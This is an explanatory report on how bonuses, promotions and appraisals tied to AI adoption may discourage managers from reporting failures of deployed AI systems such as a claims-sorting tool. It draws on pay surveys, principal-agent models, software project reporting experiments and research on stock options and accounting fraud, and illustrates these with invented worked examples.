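# How pay and careers tied to AI results affect the reporting of AI failures inside firms

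## What managers are paid for and which AI failures they could report

An AI-linked incentive is pay, promotion, appraisal or job security that depends on how far people adopt artificial intelligence, or on the results AI is supposed to bring. Several large companies added such incentives to executive bonus plans and staff reviews in 2025 and 2026. The managers and employees subject to them often work closely with the AI systems concerned, so they tend to be among the first to see one fail. If they report the failure, the firm may suspend the system, and they would then lose the adoption figures or savings that their own bonuses depend on. It is hard to establish whether these incentives reduce reporting, because outsiders usually cannot count failures that nobody reports.

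### Failures of a claims-sorting tool

Suppose a home insurer buys software that reads each new claim and sends it for immediate payment, review by a claims handler, or investigation for fraud. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The software company is the provider, which developed the system and put it on the market. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines these terms in much the same way. An insurer that built its own tool would be both provider and deployer.

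An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. An example is the tool sending a genuine fire claim to the fraud queue, so that a family waits four months for the money to repair its roof. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, gives a similar definition. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard, such as a misrouted claim that a handler catches the same afternoon. The EU's legal category of "serious incident" is much narrower, covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Most misrouted claims would probably fall outside that category, and then the only record of them is whatever the insurer's own staff write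 down.

Drift is a change in a model's accuracy over time because the data or the setting has changed. Suppose the provider trained the tool on claims from years when building costs were stable. Costs then jump, ordinary repair bills start to resemble the padded bills in the old data, and the share of claims that the tool sorts correctly falls from 92% to 84% within a year. The legal status of this drop is unsettled. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the AI Act clearly defines neither "incident" nor "malfunction", and that under European Commission guidance a system malfunctions when it misses the performance levels in the provider's technical documents. If those documents set the level at 90%, the drop is a malfunction even before any customer can show harm, but at 80% the tool would still meet its specification while its accuracy declined.

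A fairness problem means worse errors or outcomes for one group of people than for another without good reason. The tool might send genuine claims to the fraud queue twice as often when the customer writes in a second language.

These failures differ in who can see them. A handler who telephones the family with the damaged roof learns of the incident directly. Drift and fairness problems show up only in rates across thousands of claims, which a handler with thirty open files cannot work out, so someone has to want the analysis done and someone has to do it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, explain that monitoring after release matters because firms mostly test AI before release in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They drew up a list of obstacles to monitoring from workshops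 and a review of 87 papers. The list includes detecting drift, and it also includes organisational incentives and culture, which they class as common to every kind of monitoring. Their evidence is about AI, but it is qualitative and does not measure how much reporting a firm loses to its incentives.

Escalation means passing news of a failure to someone with authority to act on it. In the insurer's case, the handler may tell a team leader, who cannot switch the tool off. The failure is escalated only if the team leader then tells the claims director, who can. Underreporting is the gap between the failures people notice and those they report. It can occur when either the handler or the team leader decides not to pass the news on, and either may have money or a promotion that depends on the tool's success.

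### AI in executive pay

Few companies name AI in their executives' bonus terms. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026, the documents in which US listed companies disclose what they pay their top executives and why. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that 58 of the companies, about 2%, had brought AI into executive incentives. Only about seven of those 58 (12%) used an explicit AI metric. By August, the count had risen to 65 companies and the share with an explicit metric to 14%, according to Cockle and Haggerty (2026) in *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy*.

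The plans come in three types. Some use explicit AI metrics, which usually carry little weight. One industrial company, for example, replaced an environmental, social and governance component of its annual plan with a measure of AI adoption and use worth roughly 5%. Many more, 60% of the 58 companies, include AI in a broader goal for technology or efficiency. One of these, a specialty insurer, ties payouts directly to its efficiency and deployment goals and is the nearest real counterpart to the claims tool. At the remaining 28%, the board considers AI when it judges each executive's individual performance.

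Haggerty found that most of these companies pay for adoption, capability and transformation, and few pay for a measured financial result. He warns that a deployment metric can reward rolling out tools that hardly anyone meaningfully uses. It would also reward rolling out a tool that sorts claims badly, as long as nobody withdraws it. Some plans create the opposite incentive. At one organisation, an executive's personal goals include setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks, which gives the executive at least some reason to want bad news early.

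Mercer, another consultancy, found a much higher figure. Of 145 S&P 500 companies that filed early in 2026, 14% reported an AI metric in their short-term incentive plans and 2% in their long-term plans, while 48% cited AI as a notable accomplishment. Part of the difference is that the S&P 500 holds the largest US companies, while Pearl Meyer's sample was far broader. The two firms may also define "metric" differently, since Mercer counted any company that specifically named AI or machine learning as a performance metric and left out those that mentioned only "innovation" or "technology". A third of the communications companies and a quarter of the financial companies had a short-term AI metric, but none did in energy, materials or consumer staples.

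Some of this pay rewards selling AI rather than deploying it. Among the companies with AI metrics, Mercer found that 20% measured only sales of AI to customers, 35% only the company's internal use of AI, and 45% both. Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric* gives an example of a sales metric and an internal-use metric from 2025 filings. The network-equipment maker Juniper based 10% of its annual executive plan on winning "the AI opportunity", meaning sales into AI data centres. The chipmaker Qorvo gave a 20% weight to exploring and deploying AI tools to make its own organisation more productive, and cited lower costs as part of the reason. A Qorvo executive who hears that one of those tools does not work has a direct financial interest in whether that is true, and 20% is a large weight for a single goal.

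Counts of AI metrics in pay plans leave out most of the pay that AI results can affect, because a tool that cuts costs raises profit, and annual bonuses have long been based on profit. *What Companies Reward*, a study by Hodgson and Jones for the Conference Board, a business research group, found that just over half of the companies in the S&P 500 and the broader Russell 3000 index mix financial and nonfinancial measures in their annual plans, and that a little over two-fifths use financial measures alone. In the mixed plans, financial measures typically carry 70% to 75% of the weight. Expense measures, which respond most directly to cost savings, have become more common.

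In an invented example, the claims director has a target bonus of $100,000, and 70% of it depends on the division's profit, which is planned at $50 million. That part grows by 5% for each 1% by which profit exceeds the plan. If the tool saves $1 million in handling costs and profit comes in 2% over plan, the director collects an extra $7,000, even though the bonus has no AI measure. If the board had already built the saving into the profit target, the director would earn nothing extra from the tool, but suspending it would leave the division short of the target and could cost the director a similar sum. Cockle and Haggerty advise boards to check for this overlap between AI gains and profit targets, because adding a separate AI measure may reward the same gain twice. A $1 million saving would barely affect the bonus of a large group's chief executive, but it would matter to the head of the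 one division that runs the tool.

### AI use in appraisals and promotions

Below the executive level, the measures are usually cruder, and more of them concern AI use. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the consultancy Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership roles would require "regular adoption" of its AI tools, and that in February 2026 it began to track some senior employees' weekly log-ins. Staff in 12 European countries, on US federal contracts and in some joint ventures are exempt. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025) reported that managers at KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, would assess staff in their 2026 annual reviews on how well they had met the firm's AI objectives. KPMG was already tracking use through data from tools such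 as Microsoft's Copilot. Its US advisory arm has since set many staff a 75% usage target, and Outlook Business reports that employees worry about inflated figures.

At Starbucks, a quarter of the bonus for most technology workers depends on department goals that include AI adoption, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026). Half depends on company results and the other quarter on individual performance. The company also counts how many of its priority initiatives run on AI. An engineer whose warning led Starbucks to withdraw one of these AI initiatives would lower that count for the whole department. Paying for adoption does not make withdrawal impossible, since Starbucks had recently rolled back an AI system for counting stock in its shops, about a year after introducing it.

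Log-in counts and savings targets affect the reporting of faults differently. A senior manager at Accenture can report that a tool gives wrong answers and keep logging in every week without lowering their log-in count, but the count falls if they quietly stop using the tool. A manager with a savings target has a reason not to report the fault, because the saving disappears if the firm acts on the report.

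Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, gives its employees no credit for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them, an executive told Stoller (2026) in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Part of their bonus depends on company-level outcomes instead. Yet managers receive regular reports on each employee's AI use, and employees who do not embrace an "AI-native mindset" would drift towards a rating of under-delivering. Managers have a lot of discretion in judging mindset, so an employee who keeps bringing up the tool's mistakes could seem diligent to one manager and sceptical to another.

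It is uncertain how many employers do any of this. The best figures come from HiBob, a company that sells human-resources software, which polled 1,200 people who make decisions about AI at their firms. *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 67% said their organisation links AI proficiency to promotion, 50% to performance ratings and 28% explicitly to pay. These shares are probably higher than among employers in general, since a firm with someone in charge of AI decisions is more likely than most to care about AI skills. Proficiency is also less specific than a usage target or a savings goal. Even if the true shares are much lower, AI seems to affect far more careers through appraisal and promotion than through the executive metrics in proxy statements.

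### What a count of reports can show

All of these figures describe incentives, and none of them measures reporting. The obvious next step would be to compare the number of failure reports before and after a firm brings in an AI-linked incentive. The trouble is that the number is a product of three quantities:

reports = failures × share noticed × share escalated

Suppose the claims tool fails 100 times in a year. Staff notice half of the failures and escalate 40% of those, so the claims director receives 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 reports. The insurer then starts paying its managers for the tool's savings, and the next year the director receives 10. Each later row in this table results in 10 reports.

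| What happened | Failures | Noticed | Reported | Noticed but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Failures halved | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Share noticed halved | 100 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Share escalated halved | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Failures doubled, share escalated fell to a quarter of its old level | 200 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The director sees the number 10 whether failures halved or escalation did. If failures halved, the bonus may have done what the board hoped, because managers with a stake in the tool got it fixed. If escalation halved, the tool is as bad as before and staff are not escalating 40 known failures, up from 30.

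An incentive can change all three quantities at once, in different directions. A usage target increases the number of claims run through the tool, so failures rise even if the error rate stays constant. Perset and colleagues observe that reported incidents become more frequent as AI use grows. If failures rose to 250 while the share of known failures that staff escalated fell from 40% to 20%, the director would receive 25 reports, more than in the first year, even though staff had become half as likely to pass on a failure they knew about.

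Separating the quantities requires information from outside the reporting system. The insurer could draw 5,000 of its 50,000 claims at random and ask experienced handlers to sort them again. If they found 10 failures, the estimate for the whole year would be 100, and the director could conclude that staff were reporting about one failure in ten, down from one in five a year earlier. But the estimate is rough because failures are so rare. Ten in the sample is compatible with anything from about 50 to about 180 in the full year, so the check could not firmly rule out that failures had halved. It would also not show whether staff missed the other failures or kept quiet about them. That requires evidence of what they knew, from emails, case notes, interviews or testimony.

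Few studies measure AI-linked pay and the reporting of AI failures together. Most research that ties incentives to reporting, or to something close to it, doesn't involve AI. It covers troubled software projects, misstated company accounts, workplace injuries and bank sales. The evidence on AI comes from usage targets at particular companies, an insurer's predictions of how long patients need care, hospital models that lose accuracy, fairness testing, surveys of employees' fear of reporting, and public incident records. In most of this AI evidence, we have to infer what people stood to earn or lose by speaking up.

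## Why a manager might stay silent: the economic model and its test in software projects

Long before companies tied bonuses to AI, economists studied how pay can discourage people from reporting bad news. In their models, a manager does a job for an employer and knows more than the employer about how it is going. The employer cannot watch her all the time, so it relies on pay to guide her. But she may still not look for failures, or may not report the ones she finds.

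### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A claims manager at the home insurer, for example, can spend an hour getting handlers to use the claims-sorting tool or rereading claims to see whether the tool sorted them correctly. The insurer can count the claims that go through the tool, but not the failures she would have found by checking. Once it pays her for use of the tool, every hour of checking costs her the money she could have earned by promoting it, so she checks less.

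With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best rate of pay for the measured one is

(v₁ − d × v₂) ÷ (1 + risk term)

Here v₁ is the value to the firm of an extra hour of measured work, v₂ is the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the manager drops for each extra hour of measured work. The risk term grows when the measure is noisy or the manager dislikes uncertain pay. Suppose an hour spent promoting the tool is worth $100 to the insurer, an hour of checking is worth $120, and the manager gives up half an hour of checking for each extra hour of promotion. Even with no risk, the insurer should pay her only $40 for that extra hour, because 100 − 0.5 × 120 = 40. If checking is worth $200 an hour, the payment falls to zero and she should receive a fixed salary.

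This is how the model explains why firms pay fixed wages even where output is easy to measure and people respond strongly to bonuses. It assumes that people on a salary do some of each task willingly. If the claims manager would not have checked anything even without the bonus, d is zero and the bonus does no damage. The model also suggests giving the checking to someone whose pay does not depend on use of the tool.

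### What early warning costs the employer

A manager who has already found a failure faces a different choice, which Levitt and Snyder (1997) analyse in *Is no news bad news?* In their model, the employer offers a contract, and the manager then decides whether to work hard, which the employer cannot see. Hard work makes a high chance of success more likely. The manager next learns the project's chance of success and reports it to the employer, truthfully or not. The employer then cancels the project or lets it run. If it runs, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and the employer pays her accordingly. Her pay cannot fall below a set minimum.

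An employer pays nothing extra for a manager's honest warning as long as it does not use the warning to change the project's outcome. It can pay her purely on whether the project succeeds or fails, so she gains nothing by misstating the odds. The employer can still use the warning in other ways, for example by licensing another company's technology in case its own project fails.

Most warnings are valuable, though, because the employer will intervene. If the employer cancels the project, nobody learns whether it would have worked, and the employer loses its only evidence of how hard the manager tried. A manager who receives a bonus only for success will also never admit to odds that would lead to cancellation, since even a 10% chance of the bonus is better than nothing. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the contract should pay the manager most if the project succeeds, less if the employer cancels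 it on her warning, and least if it goes ahead and fails.

The following invented example uses the model's formulas to calculate what this costs. A project earns $1 million if it succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. For the manager, the effort of working hard is equivalent to losing $10,000. If she doesn't work hard, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If she does, higher chances become proportionally more likely, and the average chance rises from 50% to 67%. The table gives the lowest pay, on top of her minimum, that would lead her to both work hard and be honest.

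| Employer cancels if the chance of success is | Bonus for success | Pay for a warning that leads to cancellation | Average cost of this pay | Employer's average profit after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | $60,000 | None | $40,000 | $293,000 |
| Below 40% | $93,000 | $37,000 | $64,000 | $344,000 |
| Below 50% | $120,000 | $60,000 | $85,000 | $332,000 |

The employer does better by promising to let a project with a 45% chance of success run, even though it loses $100,000 on average. The manager receives the payment for a warning whether or not she worked hard, so the employer has to raise the bonus for success to keep her working. The more projects it cancels, the higher that bonus has to be. Projects just below the break-even point lose little on average, so letting them run costs less than paying the higher bonuses.

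In this example, hard work is still worth paying for, because a coasting manager would bring in only $250,000 even if the employer cancelled every project below 50%. With smaller stakes, it would not be. Levitt and Snyder prove that the option to cancel can lower, but never raise, the amount of effort worth paying for, because effort on cancelled projects is wasted and the employer must pay more to induce effort on the others.

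The promise is hard to keep because once the manager has admitted to a 45% chance, the employer would rather cancel, and she knows that before she speaks. An employer that cannot commit to it can get honest warnings only on the terms in the bottom row of the table, and in some cases it does better not to ask for them. Levitt and Snyder suggest letting the manager decide whether to cancel. With the payments in the middle row, she would cancel at the right point, because a 40% chance of $93,000 is worth about $37,000. A boss who is too busy to interfere would also help.

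This result should be applied cautiously when a failing system harms other people, because the model includes only the employer's money and the manager's. It leaves out the family waiting for its roof repair. A promise not to suspend the claims tool at every warning may well benefit the insurer but harm its customers. Levitt and Snyder also say that a lack of systematic data prevented a direct test, and they support the model with anecdotes.

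### Careers as well as bonuses

A boss can also draw conclusions about a manager from what she reports. If she recommended the claims tool and then announces that it doesn't work, the claims director may question her judgement. Economists call this a career concern, meaning that people act partly to influence what others will later believe about their ability. Sun (2024) models someone who can hide bad news, at some loss to herself, from an evaluator who decides whether and when to fire her. She hides it if she benefits enough.

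Career concerns affect even people who have no bonus, and they most affect whoever chose the system. This is one reason firms hire outsiders. Levitt and Snyder observe that a consultant can report bad news freely because they had no part in causing it, but loses that freedom after helping to change the organisation. By the same reasoning, a manager who inherited an AI tool should be more willing to criticise it than the manager who bought it.

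### One manager's decision

The following calculation combines these pieces, using invented numbers. Suppose the claims manager has discovered that the tool is sending genuine claims to the fraud queue, and her bonus depends on the tool's savings.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Her bonus | $40,000 |
| s | Chance of earning it if she stays silent and nobody finds out | 0.9 |
| q | Chance of earning it if she reports | 0.3 |
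| p | Chance that the firm traces her silence | 0.2 |
| L | Further penalty if it does, on top of losing the bonus | $30,000 |
| C | Career cost of reporting | $5,000 |
| R | Reward for reporting | $0 |

If she stays silent, she can expect (1 − p)sB − pL, which is $28,800 − $6,000 = $22,800. If she reports, she can expect qB + R − C, which is $12,000 − $5,000 = $7,000. Rearranging the two shows that she reports only if

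pL + R − C > [(1 − p)s − q]B

The left side is $1,000 and the right side is 0.42 × B. She therefore reports only if her bonus, B, is below about $2,400, and stays silent if it is $40,000.

The insurer could get her to report in several ways. A reward of $15,800 would just make up the difference, which is the logic behind paying whistleblowers. Raising the chance of tracing her silence from 20% to about 44% would also be enough, as would a penalty of about $109,000, part of which could be a clawback of earlier pay. The insurer could instead protect the bonuses of people who report. If her chance of still earning the bonus after a report rose from 30% to about 70%, she would report with no reward and no harsher penalty. The insurer could raise that chance by lowering her savings target for the months when the tool is switched off.

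A manager who cares about the customers will still report at some bonuses above the limit this calculation gives, while one who expects her colleagues to shun her for reporting will stay silent at some bonuses below it. The calculation shows which changes would make a manager more likely to report, but not how large a real bonus must be to keep her silent.

### The choice not to look

The example so far assumes that the manager knows about the failure, but she first had to decide whether to check the tool. Suppose the insurer imposes the further $30,000 penalty only on people who knew about a failure and hid it. If she never checks and the failure comes out anyway, she loses her bonus but avoids the penalty. When the tool is failing, not checking is then worth $28,800 to her, compared with $22,800 for finding the failure and hiding it, and $7,000 for reporting it.

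Measures strong enough to make a manager report a failure she already knows about may therefore be too weak to make her check for one. The $15,800 reward raises the value of reporting to $22,800, which is still $6,000 less than she can expect if she never checks. The reward must also cover the time she spends checking. If each check costs her $500 worth of effort and she thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of finding a failure, she can expect to spend $5,000 worth of effort for every failure she finds, so the reward would need to be about $26,800.

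Raising the chance of tracing has the same problem. At a 44% chance, she would report a failure she knew about, but not looking would be worth about $20,000 to her, compared with $7,000 from reporting. The chance would have to exceed 80% before she preferred to look, even if the check took no time. Harsher penalties for concealment don't help here, because a manager who never looked has concealed nothing. The insurer would have to require her to check and punish her if she didn't, or have someone else do the checking.

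This matters most for drift and fairness problems, because a manager can avoid learning about them by not asking for the analysis that would reveal them. An investigator would then find no suppressed reports, and no emails or case notes showing that she knew.

### When a bonus encourages reporting

The bonus favours silence in the example because a silent manager is much more likely to earn it than one who reports, but it can also favour reporting. Suppose the tool's mistakes quickly bring in thousands of angry phone calls, and answering them would use up the savings before the end of the year. Her chance of earning the bonus through silence might fall from 90% to 40%. If she reports early enough for the provider to repair the tool, her chance might rise from 30% to 60%. She can then expect $19,000 from reporting and $6,800 from silence. Raising the bonus to $100,000 would now give her more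 reason to report, because the difference between the two would grow from about $12,000 to $29,000.

Levitt and Snyder give the example of an airline pilot, who can be trusted to report a fault in the aircraft because the pilot is on board. If anyone doubts that the mechanic would report one, they suggest sending the mechanic along on the flight. They also cite *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement, in which companies let workers solve the problems they find and reward them for it. Managers there do not cancel the work, so workers lose nothing by pointing out a problem.

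Whether an AI-linked bonus works this way depends mostly on timing and on who bears the cost. A tool that overloads the call centre in March will reduce that year's savings. If it sends second-language customers to the fraud queue too often, it may cost the insurer nothing until a regulator or a court takes up the issue, perhaps years after the bonus has been paid. Bonuses for savings should therefore discourage managers from reporting fairness problems more than from reporting breakdowns. Bonuses for meeting usage targets should do less to encourage or discourage reports, unless a report leads the firm to withdraw the tool.

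### Evidence from software projects

Software projects closely resemble the situation in these models. A project manager often knows months before senior executives that a system will be late or won't work, and the executives may cancel the project if they find out. None of the software project studies covered here concerns AI. Some use actual status reports, but in most, people say what they would do in an imagined situation, which is close to actual reporting but not the same.

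Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, examined the reports themselves. According to an article on this line of research, reposted by the blog Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014), 56 experienced software project managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so at least 40% of their reports were too optimistic. Distortion is therefore common, but these figures don't compare managers on different pay, so they can't establish that pay is the reason. Managers also have other motives. Some of those who wrote pessimistic reports, for example, may have wanted to lower expectations so that they could beat them later.

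Experiments can separate causes better. In the main series, different people read different versions of a short story about a troubled project, imagine themselves working on it, and say how willing they would be to report the trouble. None of the versions changed anyone's bonus, so the series does not directly test the economic model's central claim, though some versions come closer than others.

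Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage the project's failure would do and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. Their model accounted for 24% of the variation in willingness to report, according to Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, a dissertation that Keil supervised. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly. As in the original, people who thought the news ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, though only inside the organisation. But people who felt more responsible were now more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, whereas in the original they were less reluctant. Because of this reversal, the link between responsibility and reluctance is weak support for any policy.

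Several later experiments varied who could be blamed for the problem. Park gave 159 students one of four versions of a story about a defective software module. In some versions an outside vendor had built the module, and in others the student was responsible for it. The students were more willing to report the defects when the vendor was at fault. The effect was modest. A difference of one standard deviation in how far they felt at fault went with a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in willingness to report, counting direct and indirect effects. The published version, *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008), adds that having a vendor to blame increases willingness to report only if the vendor cannot hide the problem from its customer. In *Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring, 2007), the chance to shift blame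 increased reporting in the United States but had no significant effect in South Korea.

These results suggest that a deployer's staff may report AI failures more readily when the firm bought the system than when they built it themselves. Buying the system would not help much if the manager who decides which failures to pass on also chose the provider.

Another of Park's experiments used 250 students and eight versions of a story about a software bug. The versions differed in whether the company had formal channels for bad news, how the project manager reacted to it, and whether top managers resembled the student in age, gender and ethnicity. The project manager's reaction had the largest effect on what Park calls a climate of silence, a shared belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Its effect was about two and a half times as strong as that of resemblance and three and a half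 times as strong as that of formal channels. The climate of silence strongly reduced students' willingness to report the bug, but most still thought it ought to be reported. The climate explained only 5% of the variation in that judgement.

This is closer to the economic model than the experiments on blame are, because Park measured the climate partly by asking whether raising the bug could be dangerous for the student's career. That danger is roughly C in the claims manager's calculation. Park also asked whether speaking up would be worth the effort, and this seems to have mattered more than the question about careers. If so, a firm that protects people who report problems but then ignores their reports will still hear too little.

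*'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2004) is the experiment that comes closest to testing the chance of being caught. It took two factors from the same economic theory as Levitt and Snyder: how management would react to the news, and how much more the employee knew than the boss, which affects how easily the employee can hide a problem. The model explained 38% of the variation in willingness to report. The rise from 24% is only a hint that people's own risks matter more than the damage a failure would do, because the explained shares are hard to compare across experiments with different stories and questions.

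*Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), a later study by Keil and other colleagues, used data from 159 experienced IT project managers to test whether people weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs, much as the claims manager does. The balance of perceived benefits and costs accounted for a significant part of the effect of most other factors in the study. This is the best support in the series for the idea that managers make this kind of calculation, but it does not show how much weight they give to a bonus compared with other costs, such as losing a boss's trust.

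All of these experiments measure intentions. The main worry about such research, which Oelrich (2021) describes in *Intention without action*, is that imagined decisions and student samples may not predict what people really do. Because the students in Park's experiments faced none of the risks that real employees would face by reporting, the experiments probably overstate how many would speak up. The differences between versions of a story may still be informative.

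Studies of real projects mostly concern scrutiny and power. Anandasivam and Premm describe a survey of 91 professionals who worked on systems for government agencies. Respondents were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important and lacking in controls. The lack of controls fits the model, in which managers are more likely to stay silent when they are unlikely to be found out. Large and important projects probably also carry larger career rewards. Power seems to matter too. According to *So How's the Project Going?*, the business association CBIA's summary of research on misreporting, subordinates report less accurately the more powerful they believe the project's leader to be. Firms that put a senior executive in charge of AI adoption to show commitment may therefore make it harder for that executive to hear about failures.

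More scrutiny can backfire, however. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) draws on 118 interviews about nine state government projects with outside auditors. Some project teams thought the auditors were unfair and of no use to the project, and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and examined the reports more closely, after which the teams trusted them even less. In the claims manager's calculation, the insurer can raise the chance of tracing without changing anything else. In these projects, closer checks also made people more guarded about what they wrote down, which would make their silence harder to trace.

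## Stock options and misreported company accounts

Company accounts provide the largest body of evidence on incentive pay and misreporting. Most of it concerns stock options, which give their holder the right to buy a company's shares at a price set in advance. An option pays off only if the share price rises above the set price, so an executive with many options has a reason to make profits look better than they are. None of this research concerns AI, and nearly all of it measures what companies told investors rather than what employees told their bosses. One study of options held by ordinary employees does come close to measuring whether they stayed silent.

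### Counting false accounts

Researchers cannot see which companies are misreporting, so they count the cases that later come to light through restatements and enforcement actions. In a restatement, a company corrects figures it has already published. In an enforcement action, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleges misconduct in a company's accounts. Studies usually assign both kinds of case to the years in which the accounts were wrong, not the year they became public.

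Many restatements correct honest mistakes. In *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013) found that companies later restated 13% of the annual results in their sample, but only 3% for reasons connected with fraud or misreporting. Enforcement actions concern more serious cases, but the SEC has the budget to pursue only some of them. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) report that the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year from 2001 to 2014, compared with 220 securities class actions by shareholders.

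Both measures, like a count of AI failure reports, depend on how many cases occur and how many of those are discovered. Suppose 6% of companies misreport, regardless of how they pay their executives. If outsiders discover half of the cases at companies that grant many options and a third of the cases elsewhere, the discovered rates are 3% and 2%. Options then seem to raise misreporting by half, even though they have no effect on it. Discovery rates could well differ in this way, because specialist lawyers search a company's reports for false statements whenever its share price drops sharply, as Dyck and colleagues point out, and companies that grant many options may have less stable share prices.

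### The dispute over options

*The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) measured how much a chief executive's options gain when the share price rises. A 1% rise might add $20,000 to the value of one chief executive's options and $300,000 to another's. The larger this gain, the more likely the company was to misreport. The chief executive's shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payouts, and salary and bonus showed no such link. An earlier study by Kedia, *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management*, covered 224 companies that restated their accounts. Those with large downward corrections had granted about 50% more options than similar companies.

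Harris and Bromiley reached a similar result using a government list of 919 restatements. According to Claims Journal's *Study Links Executive Stock Options to Higher Financial Fraud* (2007), misrepresentation was much more likely at companies where options made up a high percentage of the chief executive's pay, and at companies doing far worse than their industry. Bonuses again showed no link to misrepresentation.

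*Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared companies that the SEC had accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of companies that it had not accused. The study measured pay in several ways and found no consistent link with fraud. Compliance Week's *Link between executive comp and accounting fraud* describes what seems to be an early version of the same work, a study of 50 frauds by professors at the same three universities. In that version, however, fraud became more likely as the stock-based share of executive pay rose.

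Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the companies they compare. Large companies tend to give their chief executives more shares and options, and they may also have more accounting scandals for other reasons. Imagine 1,000 large companies and 1,000 small ones, where 800 of the large companies and 200 of the small ones pay heavily in stock. Suppose 5% of the large companies and 2% of the small ones have a scandal, regardless of pay. The 1,000 companies that pay heavily in stock then have 44 scandals and the other 1,000 have 26, although pay has no effect. Comparing only companies of similar size removes the difference.

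Most studies before 2010 matched each company that had false accounts with another of similar size in the same industry, then compared how the two paid their executives. In *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) instead used 19 characteristics, such as the company's size and growth, the chief executive's time in the job and the make-up of the board, to predict how strongly each chief executive's wealth would depend on the share price. They then paired companies where the predicted dependence was similar but the actual dependence differed. The two companies in a pair should differ in little except pay, so a difference in false accounting is easier to attribute to pay.

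Matching produced 4,559 pairs of companies for 2001 to 2005. Before matching, lawsuits and enforcement actions were more common where chief executives had more at stake in the share price. After matching, that link disappeared, and in some comparisons it reversed. In pairs that compared the highest fifth of incentives with the next fifth, the SEC alleged misreporting at nine companies with the stronger incentives and 29 with the weaker ones. This may be because executives with a lot of stock have more to lose from a scandal.

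But this result isn't firm either, because it depends on both the method and the period. Armstrong and colleagues also tried several methods on the accusations that Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew had studied. An ordinary regression again showed no link, but their own matching method showed more accusations where incentives were strongest, the opposite of what it had shown for the later years.

### Pay that rewards risk

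The 2013 study by Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues offers an explanation for these mixed results. False accounts can raise the share price, but the price can collapse if someone discovers them. Companies lose an average of 38% of their market value as a result of an SEC enforcement action. An executive who owns shares loses money in that collapse, but one who holds options may not.

Suppose a share costs $50, and false accounts would raise the price to $60 if nobody discovers them and lower it to $30 if somebody does. An executive with 100,000 shares would gain $1 million or lose $2 million. Leaving aside fines and prison, misreporting would therefore have a positive expected gain only if the chance of discovery were below one in three. An executive with 100,000 options to buy at $50, which expire at the end of the period, would gain $1 million or nothing, so the expected gain would be positive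 at any chance of discovery below 100%.

Armstrong and colleagues measured how much the wealth of each company's five highest-paid executives would change if the share price rose by 1%, and if it became more volatile. They had 20,445 annual observations of 2,446 companies from 1992 to 2009. Companies whose executives stood to gain more from volatility misreported more, on all three measures of misreporting. The same pattern held within individual companies over time. Once they accounted for sensitivity to volatility, they no longer found a link between misreporting and sensitivity to the share price, which may be why studies of price sensitivity alone had disagreed.

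In the matched pairs, companies whose pay rewarded risk more had a restatement rate of 3%, compared with 2% for the others. The rates of enforcement actions were 2% and 1%. The restatement rates are the same as in the invented example above, where pay had no effect and only the chance of discovery differed. Matching on company characteristics makes it less likely that a difference in discovery explains the result, but cannot exclude it, because nobody observes the undiscovered cases.

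Later work disputes whether stock options cause misreporting. *Risk-Taking Incentives and Earnings Management* (2020) initially finds a link between risk-rewarding pay and misreporting, but the link disappears once it controls for companies' growth opportunities and how closely others monitor them. Fast-growing companies may grant more options and also have accounts that are easier to manipulate. Executives who enjoy risk may also be more likely both to choose jobs that pay in options and to falsify accounts.

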